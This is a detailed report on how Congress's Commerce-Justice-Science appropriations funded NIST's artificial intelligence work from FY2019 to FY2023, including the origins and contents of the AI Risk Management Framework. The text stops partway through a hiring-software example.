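# How the House Commerce, Justice, Science Subcommittee funded NIST's artificial intelligence work, FY2019–FY2023

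## How Congress pays for NIST's AI work, and where it stood in FY2019

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a research agency of the US Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. In late 2018 it had about 3,000 staff and 3,500 visiting researchers, according to *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2018), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, which is Congress's research staff. It then had seven laboratories, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, working on measurement, test methods and technical standards. NIST does not regulate anyone, and companies and other agencies adopt its methods because they find them useful.

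In AI policy, people mostly know NIST for the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, and for the AI Safety Institute, which the US government announced that November. NIST had worked on AI for years before either. Congress funded this work through the annual spending bill for the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and the science agencies, known as the CJS bill. A subcommittee of the House Appropriations Committee drafts the House version.

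"AI standards and measurement" covers agreed vocabulary, agreed ways of testing AI systems, and the tests themselves. One example is the Face Recognition Vendor Test, which NIST was already running before 2019. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST staff run it on photographs the developers have never seen and count the errors. A false match occurs when the software accepts pictures of two different people as one person, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two pictures of the same person. A developer can always lower one error rate by changing how strict the software is, but this raises the other. NIST therefore compares false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate and publishes the results under the developers' names. This lets a border agency compare products on equal terms, which it could not do with the developers' own figures.

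### One year's money, from request to law

Fiscal year 2019 (FY2019) ran from 1 October 2018 to 30 September 2019. The budget process began when the President sent his request to Congress on 12 February 2018, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement* (2019). The Trump administration asked for $629.1 million for NIST, 47.5 percent less than the agency received in FY2018. Congress is not bound by such requests, and it ignored most of this one.

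The CJS subcommittee, then chaired by the Texas Republican John Culberson, wrote the House's FY2019 spending bill. The full Appropriations Committee approved it on 17 May 2018 (American Geosciences Institute, 2018), and it became H.R. 5952. In the accompanying House Report 115-704, the committee explained its amounts and gave instructions to each agency. ProPublica's record (2018) shows no major action after 24 May, when the bill went on the House calendar. The full House never voted on it, so the "House" figure for FY2019 in budget tables is the committee's figure.

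The Senate Appropriations Committee followed on 14 June with its own bill, S. 3072, and report, 115-275. Neither bill was law when the fiscal year began, so NIST ran on two continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that fund agencies at roughly the previous year's rate. The updated edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2019) records that NIST had no appropriations from 22 December. That gap was part of the government shutdown that lasted until 25 January 2019.

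Negotiators for the two chambers had meanwhile settled the CJS amounts and set them out in an explanatory statement, the document that reconciles the House and Senate versions and divides the money within accounts. The statement first appeared in January with H.R. 648, an earlier package that did not become law. The package that did, H.J. Res. 31, combined seven spending bills, with CJS as Division C. The House passed it by 300 votes to 128 and the Senate by 83 to 16 on 14 February, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which the CJS bill also funds. The President signed it the next day, four and a half months into the fiscal year.

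NIST receives its money in three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) pays for the laboratories, and its programmes include the work on AI, as Breaking Defense's *HAC Pumps Up NIST Research On Emerging Tech* (2019) noted. Industrial Technology Services supports manufacturers, and a third account pays for buildings. The amounts at each stage, in millions of dollars, were:

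| Account | FY2018 enacted | FY2019 request | House committee | Senate committee | FY2019 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRS | 724.5 | 573.4 | 720.0 | 724.5 | 724.5 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 155.0 | 15.1 | 145.0 | 155.0 | 155.0 |
| Construction of Research Facilities | 319.0 | 40.5 | 120.0 | 158.0 | 106.0 |
| NIST total | 1,198.5 | 629.1 | 985.0 | 1,037.5 | 985.5 |

The final total of $985.5 million almost exactly matched the House committee's, but only by coincidence. Congress adopted the Senate committee's figures for research and industrial services, and provided less for construction than either committee had proposed. The total fell 18 percent from FY2018 entirely because construction funding dropped after a one-time increase that year. Funding for the account that paid for AI work stayed flat. The House committee had proposed cutting that account by $4.5 million,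 and the President had proposed cutting it by $151.1 million.

### Why the bill text has no AI figure

The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 5952* (2018) does not specify any funding for AI. Its one short paragraph on STRS provides $720 million for the "necessary expenses" of NIST, available until spent, with no breakdown by laboratory or programme. The paragraph also limits a transfer to another fund to $9 million and official receptions to $5,000.

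The committee could have specified a sum for AI in the bill. The bill's next paragraph divides the money for industrial services, with $140 million for a network of centres that advise small manufacturers and $5 million for a group of manufacturing institutes. That division would have become law if the bill had passed. For laboratory research, the appropriators chose to put the detail in the committee reports and the explanatory statement, so any sum for AI would appear there.

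The U.S. Congress' *Division B-Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2019*, the explanatory statement from January, opens with the rule that it overrides the House and Senate committee reports on any subject it addresses, and that the reports still stand on everything else. For example, the House committee wanted to end Urban Dome, a NIST programme that measures the air over cities, while the Senate committee wanted it to receive at least its FY2018 funding. In the final statement, the negotiators rejected all proposed terminations and reductions in STRS, so the House instruction did not take effect. The House committee also wanted the laboratories as a whole to get no less than in FY2018, and this remained in force because the statement did not contradict it.

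The committees' instructions do not bind NIST as law. The American Institute of Physics (AIP), whose news service FYI follows science budgets, said of the FY2017 documents that they lack the authority of law but that agencies typically abide by them. Agencies have an obvious reason to comply, since the committees that wrote the instructions will also write the next year's bill.

Section 505 of the spending act also sets legal conditions on "reprogramming", which means moving money away from the purposes in the act and the accompanying report or, where the committees gave no direction, away from those in the President's request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2019* (2018), the report on S. 3072, explains that an agency must write to the appropriators at least 15 days before it moves more than $500,000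 or 10 percent between activities, whichever is less. The 10 percent threshold applies to activities smaller than $5 million, so for a $2 million activity the agency must give notice before moving more than $200,000. Starting a new programme or office requires notice whatever the sum.

Beyond requiring notice, the explanatory statement directed agencies not to reduce or reprogram any activity mentioned in the statement, or in a report passage it left unchanged, "without prior approval of the Committees". If the House and Senate committees answered differently, the agency had to reconcile them or drop the idea. Agencies also had 45 days from enactment to submit a spending plan. An agency could move some money under these rules, but not without the committees knowing. The rules protected only activities that the appropriators named or the President's request described. Agency managers largely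 decided the size of any others.

### Floors, ceilings and increases

How much money an instruction secures depends on its exact wording. The Senate committee's report contains most of these wordings within a few pages.

"No less than" sets a minimum. The committee wanted NIST to spend no less than $2 million on research into the security of internet-connected industrial equipment, so NIST could comply by spending $3 million but not $1.5 million. "Up to" sets a maximum. The committee allowed up to $5 million for a consortium on quantum science, so NIST could comply by spending any amount up to that, including nothing. It would therefore be a mistake to add the two figures and conclude that Congress had provided $7 million. The weakest language is when a committee "encourages" or "urges" NIST to do something without specifying an amount.

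None of this wording adds money to the account. A floor reserves part of STRS for one purpose, which helps the people who run the favoured programme. But if STRS stays flat, as it did in FY2019, the money for a new or higher floor has to come from other work that STRS funds.

Increases are harder to interpret. In the FY2019 statement, Congress gave the Minority Business Development Agency $40 million and described this as $1 million more than the year before, so the earlier figure was $39 million. It gave a marine debris programme "$500,000 above the enacted level" without stating what that level was, so readers need another document to work out the total.

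A floor tied to the previous year's funding also sets no definite amount until that year's funding is known. *FY19 Appropriations Bills* (Henry 2018), published by FYI, noted that NIST had not yet set the laboratories' FY2018 amount when the House committee asked that they receive at least that much. The latest figure available was $605 million, for FY2017. The laboratories' budget line would eventually supply the FY2018 figure, but NIST's AI work had no published total to serve as a baseline.

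### AI in the FY2019 documents

In the final statement's single paragraph on STRS, the negotiators named thirteen programmes and offices that were to get at least their FY2018 funding, including cybersecurity and privacy, quantum science, advanced communications, and the office that coordinates standards. AI is not on the list, and the NIST section has no paragraph about it. *Final FY19 Appropriations* (Schwarber, 2019) reports the same amounts and the same guarantee in the enacted law.

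The two committee reports also matter because any language in them that was left unchanged stayed in force. The NIST section of the Senate report covers football helmets, recycled plastics, graphene and a mineral that makes concrete crumble, but not AI. The best evidence for the House report is Henry's side-by-side comparison of the two reports' language on NIST, which has a House entry on the security of connected devices but none on AI. The comparison is incomplete; it omits the Senate passages on concrete and regenerative medicine, for instance, so it could also leave out a sentence or two from the House report.

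Congress therefore very likely, though not quite certainly, gave NIST no AI instruction of any kind for FY2019. NIST could still spend part of its $724.5 million for research and services on AI, and it did. But no required minimum protected that spending. Under the reprogramming rules, its only protection was whatever the President's request provided, and that request proposed cutting the account by a fifth.

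### Authorization without money

One 2018 bill did single out AI at NIST, but it was an authorization bill, not a spending bill. Congress normally handles programmes in two kinds of law. An authorization creates a programme or a duty and may name a sum for it, while an appropriation provides the money. Different committees write the two, and they don't have to agree.

The Congressional Research Service has collected examples from NIST's history of funding that did not match what Congress had authorized. Laws passed in 2007 and 2010 authorized rising amounts for NIST as part of a plan to double federal spending on the physical sciences. Appropriations fell short of those amounts, the authorizations lapsed after FY2013, and by FY2016 the NIST accounts covered by the plan had grown 42.3 percent over ten years. A 2014 law set up a network of manufacturing institutes and allowed the Department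 of Energy to transfer up to $250 million to NIST for it, but as of late 2018 the department had transferred nothing. In FY2013, by contrast, Congress gave NIST $14.5 million for a program of industry research consortia that no authorization law had created.

The 2018 bill, H.R. 6229, would have reauthorized NIST as a whole. Section 6, "Artificial intelligence and data science," would have given the Secretary of Commerce a duty to carry out through NIST's director. Money clauses elsewhere in the bill depended on separate appropriations. Under the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published, the Secretary "shall devote" $11 million to standards for composite materials in FY2019, but "subject to the availability of appropriations" and out of funds that another law would have to provide. The science committee's report, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) printed that autumn,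 has an $80 million clause with the same condition. Even if H.R. 6229 had passed, NIST would have needed the CJS appropriators to pay for the AI work. The bill did not pass, and NIST went through FY2019 with no AI duty in statute.

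## The first AI increases and the order to write a risk framework, FY2020 and FY2021

The appropriators turned to NIST's AI work the following year, after Democrats won the House in November 2018 and José Serrano of New York replaced Culberson as chairman of the CJS subcommittee. In its FY2020 report, from June 2019, the House Appropriations Committee included one sentence on AI at NIST. The committee recommended $4 million above the FY2019 level, saying AI could lead to technologies and discoveries that improve Americans' lives, but did not assign NIST a specific task for the money.

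The Senate Appropriations Committee later recommended twice as much, an increase of $8 million over the FY2019 level, for NIST's AI research and measurement science. The money was to support "Industries of the Future", the Trump administration's name for a group of technologies it wanted to promote. The committee also told NIST to spend it on developing resources that government, companies and universities could use to train and test AI systems, model their behaviour and compare them.

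The final explanatory statement appeared in the Congressional Record (2019) on 17 December 2019. Under the heading "Industries of the Future", the negotiators adopted both committees' language on AI and provided $8 million above the FY2019 level. The sum and the heading both match the Senate committee's text, which almost certainly explains why the final increase was double the House proposal. For quantum science, the House committee had proposed an increase of at least $8 million and the Senate committee $10 million, and the negotiators settled on $10 million.

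Total STRS funding rose by $29.5 million to $754 million, slightly more than either committee had proposed, so the increase for AI did not require cuts to other laboratory work.

The negotiators also adopted a Senate committee passage encouraging NIST to meet the growing demand for the Face Recognition Vendor Test and to include a more diverse range of people and settings in the test photographs. They added an instruction to keep securing the personal data involved, but did not specify funding for any of this work.

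### The executive order and NIST's plan

On 11 February 2019, four days before he signed the FY2019 spending act, President Trump issued Executive Order 13859 on American leadership in AI. Executive orders cannot provide funding, but this one directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to write a plan for how federal agencies should take part in developing technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies". House and Senate appropriators later reused the three adjectives almost unchanged.

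NIST submitted the plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), on 9 August 2019. The plan named nine areas that needed AI standards. Five are technical groundwork: shared vocabulary, data, metrics, networking, and ways to test performance and report the results. The other four are safety, risk management, trustworthiness and how people interact with AI systems.

NIST included accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security under trustworthiness. "Reliable" and "trustworthy" therefore overlap in NIST's usage, and the order's three adjectives do not name three properties that could be tested separately. NIST also admitted that people had limited ability to analyse the decisions of AI systems or measure the systems' trustworthiness. It considered some areas, such as communications, to have plenty of standards, while standards bodies were only starting to consider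 trustworthiness.

NIST argued in the plan that standards bodies that act too early may produce standards that do not fit the technology and that hold back innovation, but that if they wait too long, established companies may already have built around something else. NIST also found broad agreement that standards should take ethical and social questions into account, but doubted that there was yet enough science to write the provisions.

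NIST recommended that agencies across the government coordinate their work on AI standards and build up expert staff, with a career path that rewards standards work; fund research on how to build trustworthiness into standards; expand partnerships with companies and universities; and work with other countries while tracking foreign governments' standards strategies. On risk, NIST asked only for research "to inform standardization of risk management strategies" and did not propose writing a risk framework itself.

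The House committee had finished its FY2020 report two months before NIST submitted the plan. The FY2021 bill was its first chance to respond.

### The House proposal for FY2021

In July 2020, with Serrano still chairing the subcommittee, the committee issued House Report 116-455 (U.S. Congress, 2020). It contained four paragraphs on AI, up from a single sentence in the earlier report.

The committee recommended an increase of "no less than" $10 million over the FY2020 level for AI research. Its priorities had also changed. A year earlier, the House had proposed twice as large an increase for quantum science as for AI, but now it proposed $8 million for quantum science and $10 million for AI.

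The next paragraph, "Framework for Managing AI Risks", mattered most for what followed. The committee wanted federal agencies and outside groups to coordinate so that AI projects would support reliable, robust and trustworthy systems. It therefore directed NIST to use part of the AI increase to set up a "multi-stakeholder process", meaning one that includes companies, researchers, advocacy groups and other agencies. Read literally, the process was only to identify the steps needed to develop a framework for managing risks to the reliability, robustness and trustworthiness of AI systems. NIST had 180 days from enactment to establish how it would work with stakeholders and to identify a timeline. But it then had to update the committee twice a year until the framework was final and public, so the committee plainly expected a finished framework.

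A third paragraph dealt with "data characterization", or standard ways of describing what a data set contains. The committee gave the example of attribution, saying that people building automatic detection models can search sample data more easily if the data include proper information about their source. The committee only encouraged NIST to plan how agencies would work with companies on such standards, and it set no funding amount or deadline.

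In the last paragraph, the committee praised the 2019 plan by name, encouraged NIST to carry out its recommendations, and directed it to act on two of them. NIST was to develop a career path for federal staff who work on AI standards, in consultation with the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. It was also to study the AI standards strategies of foreign governments and standards organisations. The Commerce Department had to report on progress "no less than 180 days after" enactment. The committee surely meant "no more than", since the printed wording sets an earliest date rather than a deadline.

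Schwarber (2020) attributed NIST's larger role in AI partly to the executive order in *FY21 Budget Outlook*. The House text supports this, since the committee took its vocabulary, the career path and the attention to foreign strategies from the order and the plan written in response.

### What the final statement changed

For FY2021, the negotiators provided "no less than $6,500,000 above the fiscal year 2020 level" for NIST's AI research, about two thirds of the increase the House had proposed. Their text is in the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Lowey*, named for Nita Lowey, who chaired the full House Appropriations Committee.

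| Millions of dollars | House committee | Senate committee | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, FY2020, above FY2019 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| AI, FY2021, above FY2020 | at least 10.0 | no formal report | at least 6.5 |
| STRS, FY2020 | 751.0 | 753.5 | 754.0 |
| STRS, FY2021 | 789.0 | no formal report | 788.0 |

The negotiators gave no reason for the lower floor. The size of the STRS account does not explain it, because the final amount was only $1 million below the House figure. However, they set aside $16.35 million of the account's growth for "adjustments to base", which cover inflation, and also trimmed the quantum increase to $6.5 million. The lower AI figure may also have come from the Senate. *Final FY21 Appropriations* (Schwarber, 2021) explains that the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft report but never formally submitted it, and that the negotiators incorporated language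 from the draft into the final statement.

The House report mattered more in FY2021 because there was no formal Senate report, as there had been in FY2019 and FY2020. In the opening rules for the CJS division, the negotiators gave House Report 116-455 "the same weight" as their own statement, except where they addressed a subject differently. The House committee's directions on the career path and foreign strategies therefore took effect even though the negotiators did not mention them. The reprogramming rules also protected NIST's AI work, which they had not done in FY2019.

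The negotiators adopted the data characterization paragraph unchanged and rewrote the one on the risk framework. Under the new wording, the stakeholder process was to develop an "AI Risk Management Framework" itself, without the House's preliminary stage of identifying steps. NIST later released the framework under that name. The negotiators kept the 180-day deadline but applied it only to setting up the process for engaging stakeholders. They dropped the request for a timeline within that period and described the work as "multi-year". They neither repeated nor rejected the twice-yearly updates, so the most natural reading of their own rule is that the updates were still due.

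The size of NIST's AI budget remained unclear. Schwarber noted that NIST's latest budget justification, the document in which an agency defends its request to Congress, did not report the FY2020 AI level to which the $6.5 million was to be added. The level for quantum science was known to be $40 million, so its new minimum was $46.5 million. Outsiders could not calculate the minimum for AI or check whether NIST had met it.

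### How NIST planned to use the money

NIST presented its plans on 3 February 2021 to its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The slides, NIST's *FY 2021 Budget Review* (2021), list three uses for the $6.5 million: taking a larger part in developing international AI standards, doing more research on data characterization and data standards, and developing a "Framework for Trustworthy AI". The slide on AI does not show how much of the money went to the framework or to either of the other uses.

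These uses follow the House report closely, most clearly in data characterization. However, NIST described the framework as "called for in the NDAA", the annual defence authorization act, although the spending law had funded and ordered it five weeks earlier.

The slides list ten programme increases totalling $20.25 million, with the two largest going to AI and quantum science. Adding the $16.35 million for inflation brings the total to $36.6 million, but STRS grew by only $34 million. NIST presumably covered the remaining $2.6 million by ending or shrinking other work in the account.

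NIST took longer to reply on the 2019 plan. Its *A Report to Congress* is dated 1 March 2022, fourteen months after the spending act became law. That was about eight months late under the House report's separate direction on "AI Talent", which asked for an account of the career path "no later than 180 days after enactment". It was not late as the implementation report, because of the error in the House text.

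By then the government had an AI standards coordinator, Elham Tabassi of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and an interagency working group set up in April 2021. Tabassi had surveyed agencies and learned that few took a direct part in AI standards work. Some thought more involvement was worthwhile but lacked the resources. NIST had not finished the career path and was still working with the Office of Personnel Management on a new federal job category for AI. It had also not yet begun a planned year-long study of standards work around the world, including China's role in international standards bodies. The House committee had set aside no money for the career path or the study.

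### The National AI Initiative Act

The defence act that NIST cited became law on 1 January 2021. Section 5301 of its Division E, the National AI Initiative Act, gave NIST statutory AI duties, which it had lacked in FY2019. The text is now section 278h-1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code.

The section gives NIST a four-part mission. NIST "shall" advance frameworks, standards and methods for AI. It "shall" also support the development of a "risk-mitigation framework" for deploying AI systems, standards that promote trustworthy systems, and standards for testing training data and applications for bias.

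The section then gives a longer list of optional activities. NIST's director may support research on the security of data sets, on AI chips, on whether systems withstand unexpected inputs and deliberate attacks, on auditing methods and safety benchmarks, and on how developers should document their models. The director may also produce data sets and support research institutes. These optional activities include much of what people now call AI safety testing. The section authorizes rising yearly sums for all of this, starting with $64 million for FY2021, but does not appropriate the money.

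Three of the director's duties had deadlines. Within one year, the director had to develop guidance on voluntary data sharing and best practices for documenting the data sets used to train AI systems, including where the data came from and which populations they leave out. The director also had to "work to develop" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI systems within two years, by 1 January 2023, and to update it periodically. Congress probably expected a finished framework by that date, but that wording is looser than a duty to publish one.

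Congress was more specific about the contents. The framework must provide standards and practices for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. It must set common definitions for terms including explainability, safety, privacy, fairness and bias, and include case studies. It may not require anyone to use particular technology products.

NIST thus received two orders for the same framework within a week.

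| | FY2021 spending act and statement | National AI Initiative Act |
|---|---|---|
| Became law | 27 December 2020 | 1 January 2021 |
| What NIST must do | Establish a multi-stakeholder process to develop the framework | "Work to develop" and periodically update the framework |
| Subject | Reliability, robustness and trustworthiness of AI systems | Trustworthy AI systems, with a list of required contents |
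| Deadline | Process in place within 180 days, by 25 June 2021 | Two years, by 1 January 2023 |
| Force | Committee direction in the statement, not law | Binding law |
| Money | At least $6.5 million more for AI research as a whole | Authorized sums only |

The two orders complemented each other. The appropriators provided money and an early deadline that forced NIST to start. The Act made the framework a legal duty, specified what it had to contain and set a date for completing it. The Act also remains in force, whereas directions in an explanatory statement apply to one year's funding. The FY2021 negotiators, for example, had to tell NIST to keep following the previous year's Senate language on face recognition testing.

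### Who asked for the framework first

The appropriators proposed their order in July 2020, and it took effect five days before the Act. These dates don't establish who had the idea, because the leaders of the House science committee had introduced a bill before July 2020.

Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired that committee, introduced H.R. 6216 on 12 March 2020 with Republican and Democratic cosponsors. Section 301(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) already contains a voluntary risk management framework, a two-year deadline and the phrase "shall work to develop". The authorized sums match those in the final Act. The framework was prominent enough to appear in the House Science Committee Democrats' one-page summary of the bill. One of the endorsements they collected, from the policy director Christian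 Troncoso, praised the plan for a NIST-led process to develop "an AI risk management framework".

Next, Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, and two other senators introduced S. 3891 on 4 June 2020, according to LegiScan's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2020* (2020), a page in a legislation-tracking database. The bill's text in U.S. Congress' *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2020* (2020) would have added a section 22A to NIST's founding law, with a duty to support a "risk-mitigation framework for deploying artificial intelligence". The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version on 22 July. In that version, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2020* (2020), the opening of NIST's mission is almost word for word what Congress enacted.

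Neither bill passed on its own, but section 5301 of the defence act appears to combine them. The mission and the placement in NIST's founding law match the Senate bill, while the framework subsection and the dollar amounts match H.R. 6216. The Act also softens the House text by changing "shall" to "may" for research on safety, auditing and benchmarks.

The House science committee's leaders were therefore the first to propose in legislation that NIST write the framework, four months before the House appropriators did. Serrano's subcommittee may have borrowed the idea. Given the timing, its members or staff probably knew of H.R. 6216, but they used the executive order's vocabulary rather than the bill's. They could also have built on NIST's own plan, which included risk management as one of its nine areas. The appropriators' order was, however, the first to take effect and the only one that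 came with funding.

Later accounts often leave out the appropriators. The Partnership on AI (2021), a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and advocacy groups, traced Congress's instruction to the Act alone, much as NIST had in its February slides. But when NIST asked the public for advice on the framework that July, it cited both House Report 116-455 and section 5301 in a footnote to its notice in the Federal Register (2021), the government's daily journal.

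## Drafting and releasing the risk framework, FY2022 and FY2023

NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework between July 2021 and January 2023, while Congress worked on two more CJS bills. Matt Cartwright, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had become chair of the House subcommittee after Serrano retired. The Biden administration wanted much larger science budgets than its predecessor had. For FY2022, NIST (2021) requested $15 million more for "Partnerships, Research, and Standards to Advance Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence", out of $96.1 million in new programme funding for STRS.

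In House Report 117-97, from July 2021, the House Appropriations Committee (2021) proposed raising NIST's AI funding by "no less than" $12.5 million above the FY2021 level. As in FY2020, it did not assign the money to a specific task. The committee also reminded NIST of the FY2021 order to develop a risk framework and asked for an update "as soon as is practicable". Within 270 days of enactment, NIST was to review the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary advisory body that Congress had created in 2018, and explain how it would act on the recommendations relevant to NIST.

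The Senate Appropriations Committee offered a larger increase than the House, but its "up to" $15 million was a ceiling and therefore a weaker commitment. It also wrote more about the framework than the House did. The European Commission had just proposed its AI Act, a law with binding rules for high-risk AI systems, and the committee hoped the framework would keep the United States and Europe aligned on the technical aspects of managing AI risk. NIST had to finish while the Europeans were still negotiating for that to happen, so the committee wanted a progress report within 180 days, with a timeline for the framework's first version.

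### A floor of $31 million

The FY2022 spending act became law on 15 March 2022, five and a half months into the fiscal year. The accompanying statement, U.S. Congress' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2022* (2022), provided "no less than $31,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science. It did not adopt the House's funding levels for STRS programmes, and so dropped the $12.5 million increase.

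For the first time in these bills, the minimum for NIST's AI work was stated as a total. No FY2021 level had been published, so the total did not show whether the programme had grown. *NIST Budget*, Ambrose's (2022) analysis for AIP's news service, described the $31 million as roughly level with existing funding. If that is right, almost none of the House's proposed increase remained.

The STRS account helps to explain why. It rose from $788 million to $850 million, but $37.6 million of the increase went to earmarks, which are projects that individual members of Congress request for named recipients. Congress had just revived earmarks after a ten-year break. That left $24.4 million for NIST's own programmes, less than the $31.4 million NIST had estimated it needed just to keep up with inflation. The House committee had proposed $937.6 million for the account and the Senate committee $913.1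 million, and either would have left much more money available for AI.

The negotiators took most of their AI instructions to NIST from the Senate committee but left out its passage on Europe. They repeated the direction from the Senate's FY2020 report to develop resources for training, testing, modelling and comparing AI systems. They also told NIST to continue the framework process and adopted the requirement for a progress report within 180 days, by 11 September 2022. This restored the demand for a timeline that negotiators had dropped in FY2021.

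As in FY2021, House directions that the negotiators did not change remained in effect. The negotiators dropped the House committee's proposed AI funding, but the committee's requested review of the national security commission's report was still due by 10 December 2022.

Congress encouraged NIST to meet growing demand for its face recognition vendor test and to improve it along the lines of that same FY2020 Senate report. Besides more varied test images, the Senate Appropriations Committee had this time specifically asked for educational material, standards for image quality, and better protection for templates, the numerical records that software makes from faces. The negotiators set aside no money for the test. NIST had to pay for any improvement "within funding provided", so more face recognition testing could mean less money for other AI work, including the framework.

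### Eighteen months of drafts

NIST held workshops on explainable AI and on AI measurement in the first half of 2021. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2023 Budget Submission to Congress* (2022) places both before the launch of the framework effort. The public process began with the request for information on 29 July 2021, about a month after the FY2021 negotiators' deadline for having a stakeholder process in place. NIST may have settled its plans internally before then.

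| Date | NIST's step | Funding at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Request for information | FY2021 act, with at least $6.5 million more for AI than in FY2020 |
| December 2021 | Concept paper | Continuing resolution, at roughly the FY2021 rate |
| March 2022 | First draft | FY2022 act, two days old |
| August 2022 | Second draft | FY2022 act, with at least $31 million for AI |
| January 2023 | Version 1.0 | FY2023 act, four weeks old |

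In the concept paper, NIST proposed four functions for managing AI risk, and it kept them in every later version. It made more changes to its list of what makes a system trustworthy. In the first draft, NIST sorted the properties into technical characteristics, "socio-technical" characteristics and guiding principles such as fairness. In the second, it replaced these three groups with a single list of seven characteristics that included fairness, reliability and security. NIST held three public workshops and received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations.

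NIST drafted nearly all of the framework with money from the FY2021 and FY2022 acts, and only the FY2021 act contained a definite increase for AI. The larger sums that the House proposed in 2021 and 2022 never reached the people writing the framework.

### The FY2023 money

For FY2023, NIST asked for another $15 million and 16 new positions, now under the title "Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Centric Challenges". According to Ambrose, NIST planned to set up testbeds for regularly benchmarking different AI systems on the same tests, and to expand its research on trustworthiness.

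Cartwright's subcommittee was less ambitious than the year before. In *House Report 117-395*, the House Appropriations Committee proposed at least $9 million more for AI. It also repeated its reminder about the framework word for word, although NIST had published a full draft by then. The Senate Appropriations Committee again chose a higher figure with weaker wording, proposing "up to" $12 million more in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice*.

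The FY2023 act became law on 29 December 2022. The negotiators again declined to adopt the House's programme levels for STRS and provided at least $4 million more for AI than in FY2022. They repeated the previous year's direction on resources for training and testing AI systems, and told NIST to continue its work on the risk framework. NIST first released the framework four weeks after the act became law.

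| AI at NIST, millions of dollars | NIST request | House committee | Senate committee | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2022 | 15.0 more | at least 12.5 more | up to 15.0 more | at least 31.0 in total |
| FY2023 | 15.0 more | at least 9.0 more | up to 12.0 more | at least 4.0 more |

The FY2023 minimum is uncertain because the $4 million increase could be added to either the FY2022 floor or NIST's FY2022 spending. The floor was $31 million, while AIP's *FY23 Budget Outcomes* (2023) puts the FY2022 AI budget at about $34 million. Adding the increase to the floor gives a minimum of $35 million, which NIST could have met by spending only about $1 million more than the year before. Adding it to the FY2022 budget gives about $38 million. AIP adopted the higher reading, which fits the purpose of an increase better.

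AI funding grew slightly faster than the STRS account as a whole. It rose by $4 million from $34 million, or about 12 percent, while AIP calculated that STRS grew 9 percent, excluding earmarks and one-time funds.

Two other sums in the FY2023 documents concern AI but do not belong in this total. Congress allowed up to $8 million for a new initiative on standards for "critical and emerging technologies". NIST wanted to train "standards liaisons" across the government and set up a centre to prepare for international negotiations on standards. Ambrose listed AI as one of six fields for the initiative, along with quantum science, biotechnology, privacy, advanced manufacturing and advanced communications, and Congress did not reserve a share for AI. The House Appropriations Committee, citing China's growing activity in standards bodies, had wanted at least $9.5 million for this work, $6.5 million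 more than in FY2022, but the negotiators replaced that minimum with the $8 million maximum.

The other sum is a $2 million earmark, which the House Appropriations Committee listed for the Center for Equitable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Morgan State University, a historically Black university in Baltimore. Earmarks of this kind are counted under STRS, but NIST passes the money on and oversees the project. The money does not pay for NIST's own staff or tests.

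### The direction on algorithmic bias

In FY2023, the House Appropriations Committee added one new subject, under the heading "Algorithmic Bias". It encouraged NIST to explore ways to "understand, measure, and manage" bias in AI systems, meaning results that are systematically worse for some groups of people than for others. It also encouraged NIST to give organisations technical guidance on testing an algorithm for bias before they adopt it. The final negotiators adopted this text.

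NIST had already published a draft on identifying and managing bias in June 2021 and a final version in March 2022, a few months before the House report. The committee was therefore mostly endorsing existing work, and it used the weakest wording available and provided no money for it. Its suggestion about testing before adoption was more specific because it addressed organisations that buy AI systems, many of which cannot inspect how the software was built.

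### What is in the framework

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not check whether anyone follows it. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and it counts harm to people, organisations and the wider environment. The framework does not set how much risk organisations should accept.

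According to NIST, a trustworthy AI system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and warns that the characteristics can conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when there is little data, and the loss may mainly affect small groups.

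The practical part of the framework consists of four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and staff training, and applies across the other three functions. Under "Map", an organisation works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Under "Measure", it tests and tracks those risks. Under "Manage", it decides what to do about them, including whether to use the system at all. Most subcategories describe a result, such as a documented account of the system's intended purpose, and leave the method to the organisation.

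Suppose a company wants to buy software that screens job applications. Under Govern, it makes one manager answerable for the software and sets rules for products from outside suppliers. Under Map, the company records that the software will only choose whom to interview, that rejected applicants bear most of the harm from errors, and that it will not accept a selection rate for any group below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. (US employment regulators have long used that ratio as a rule of thumb. It does not come from NIST.)

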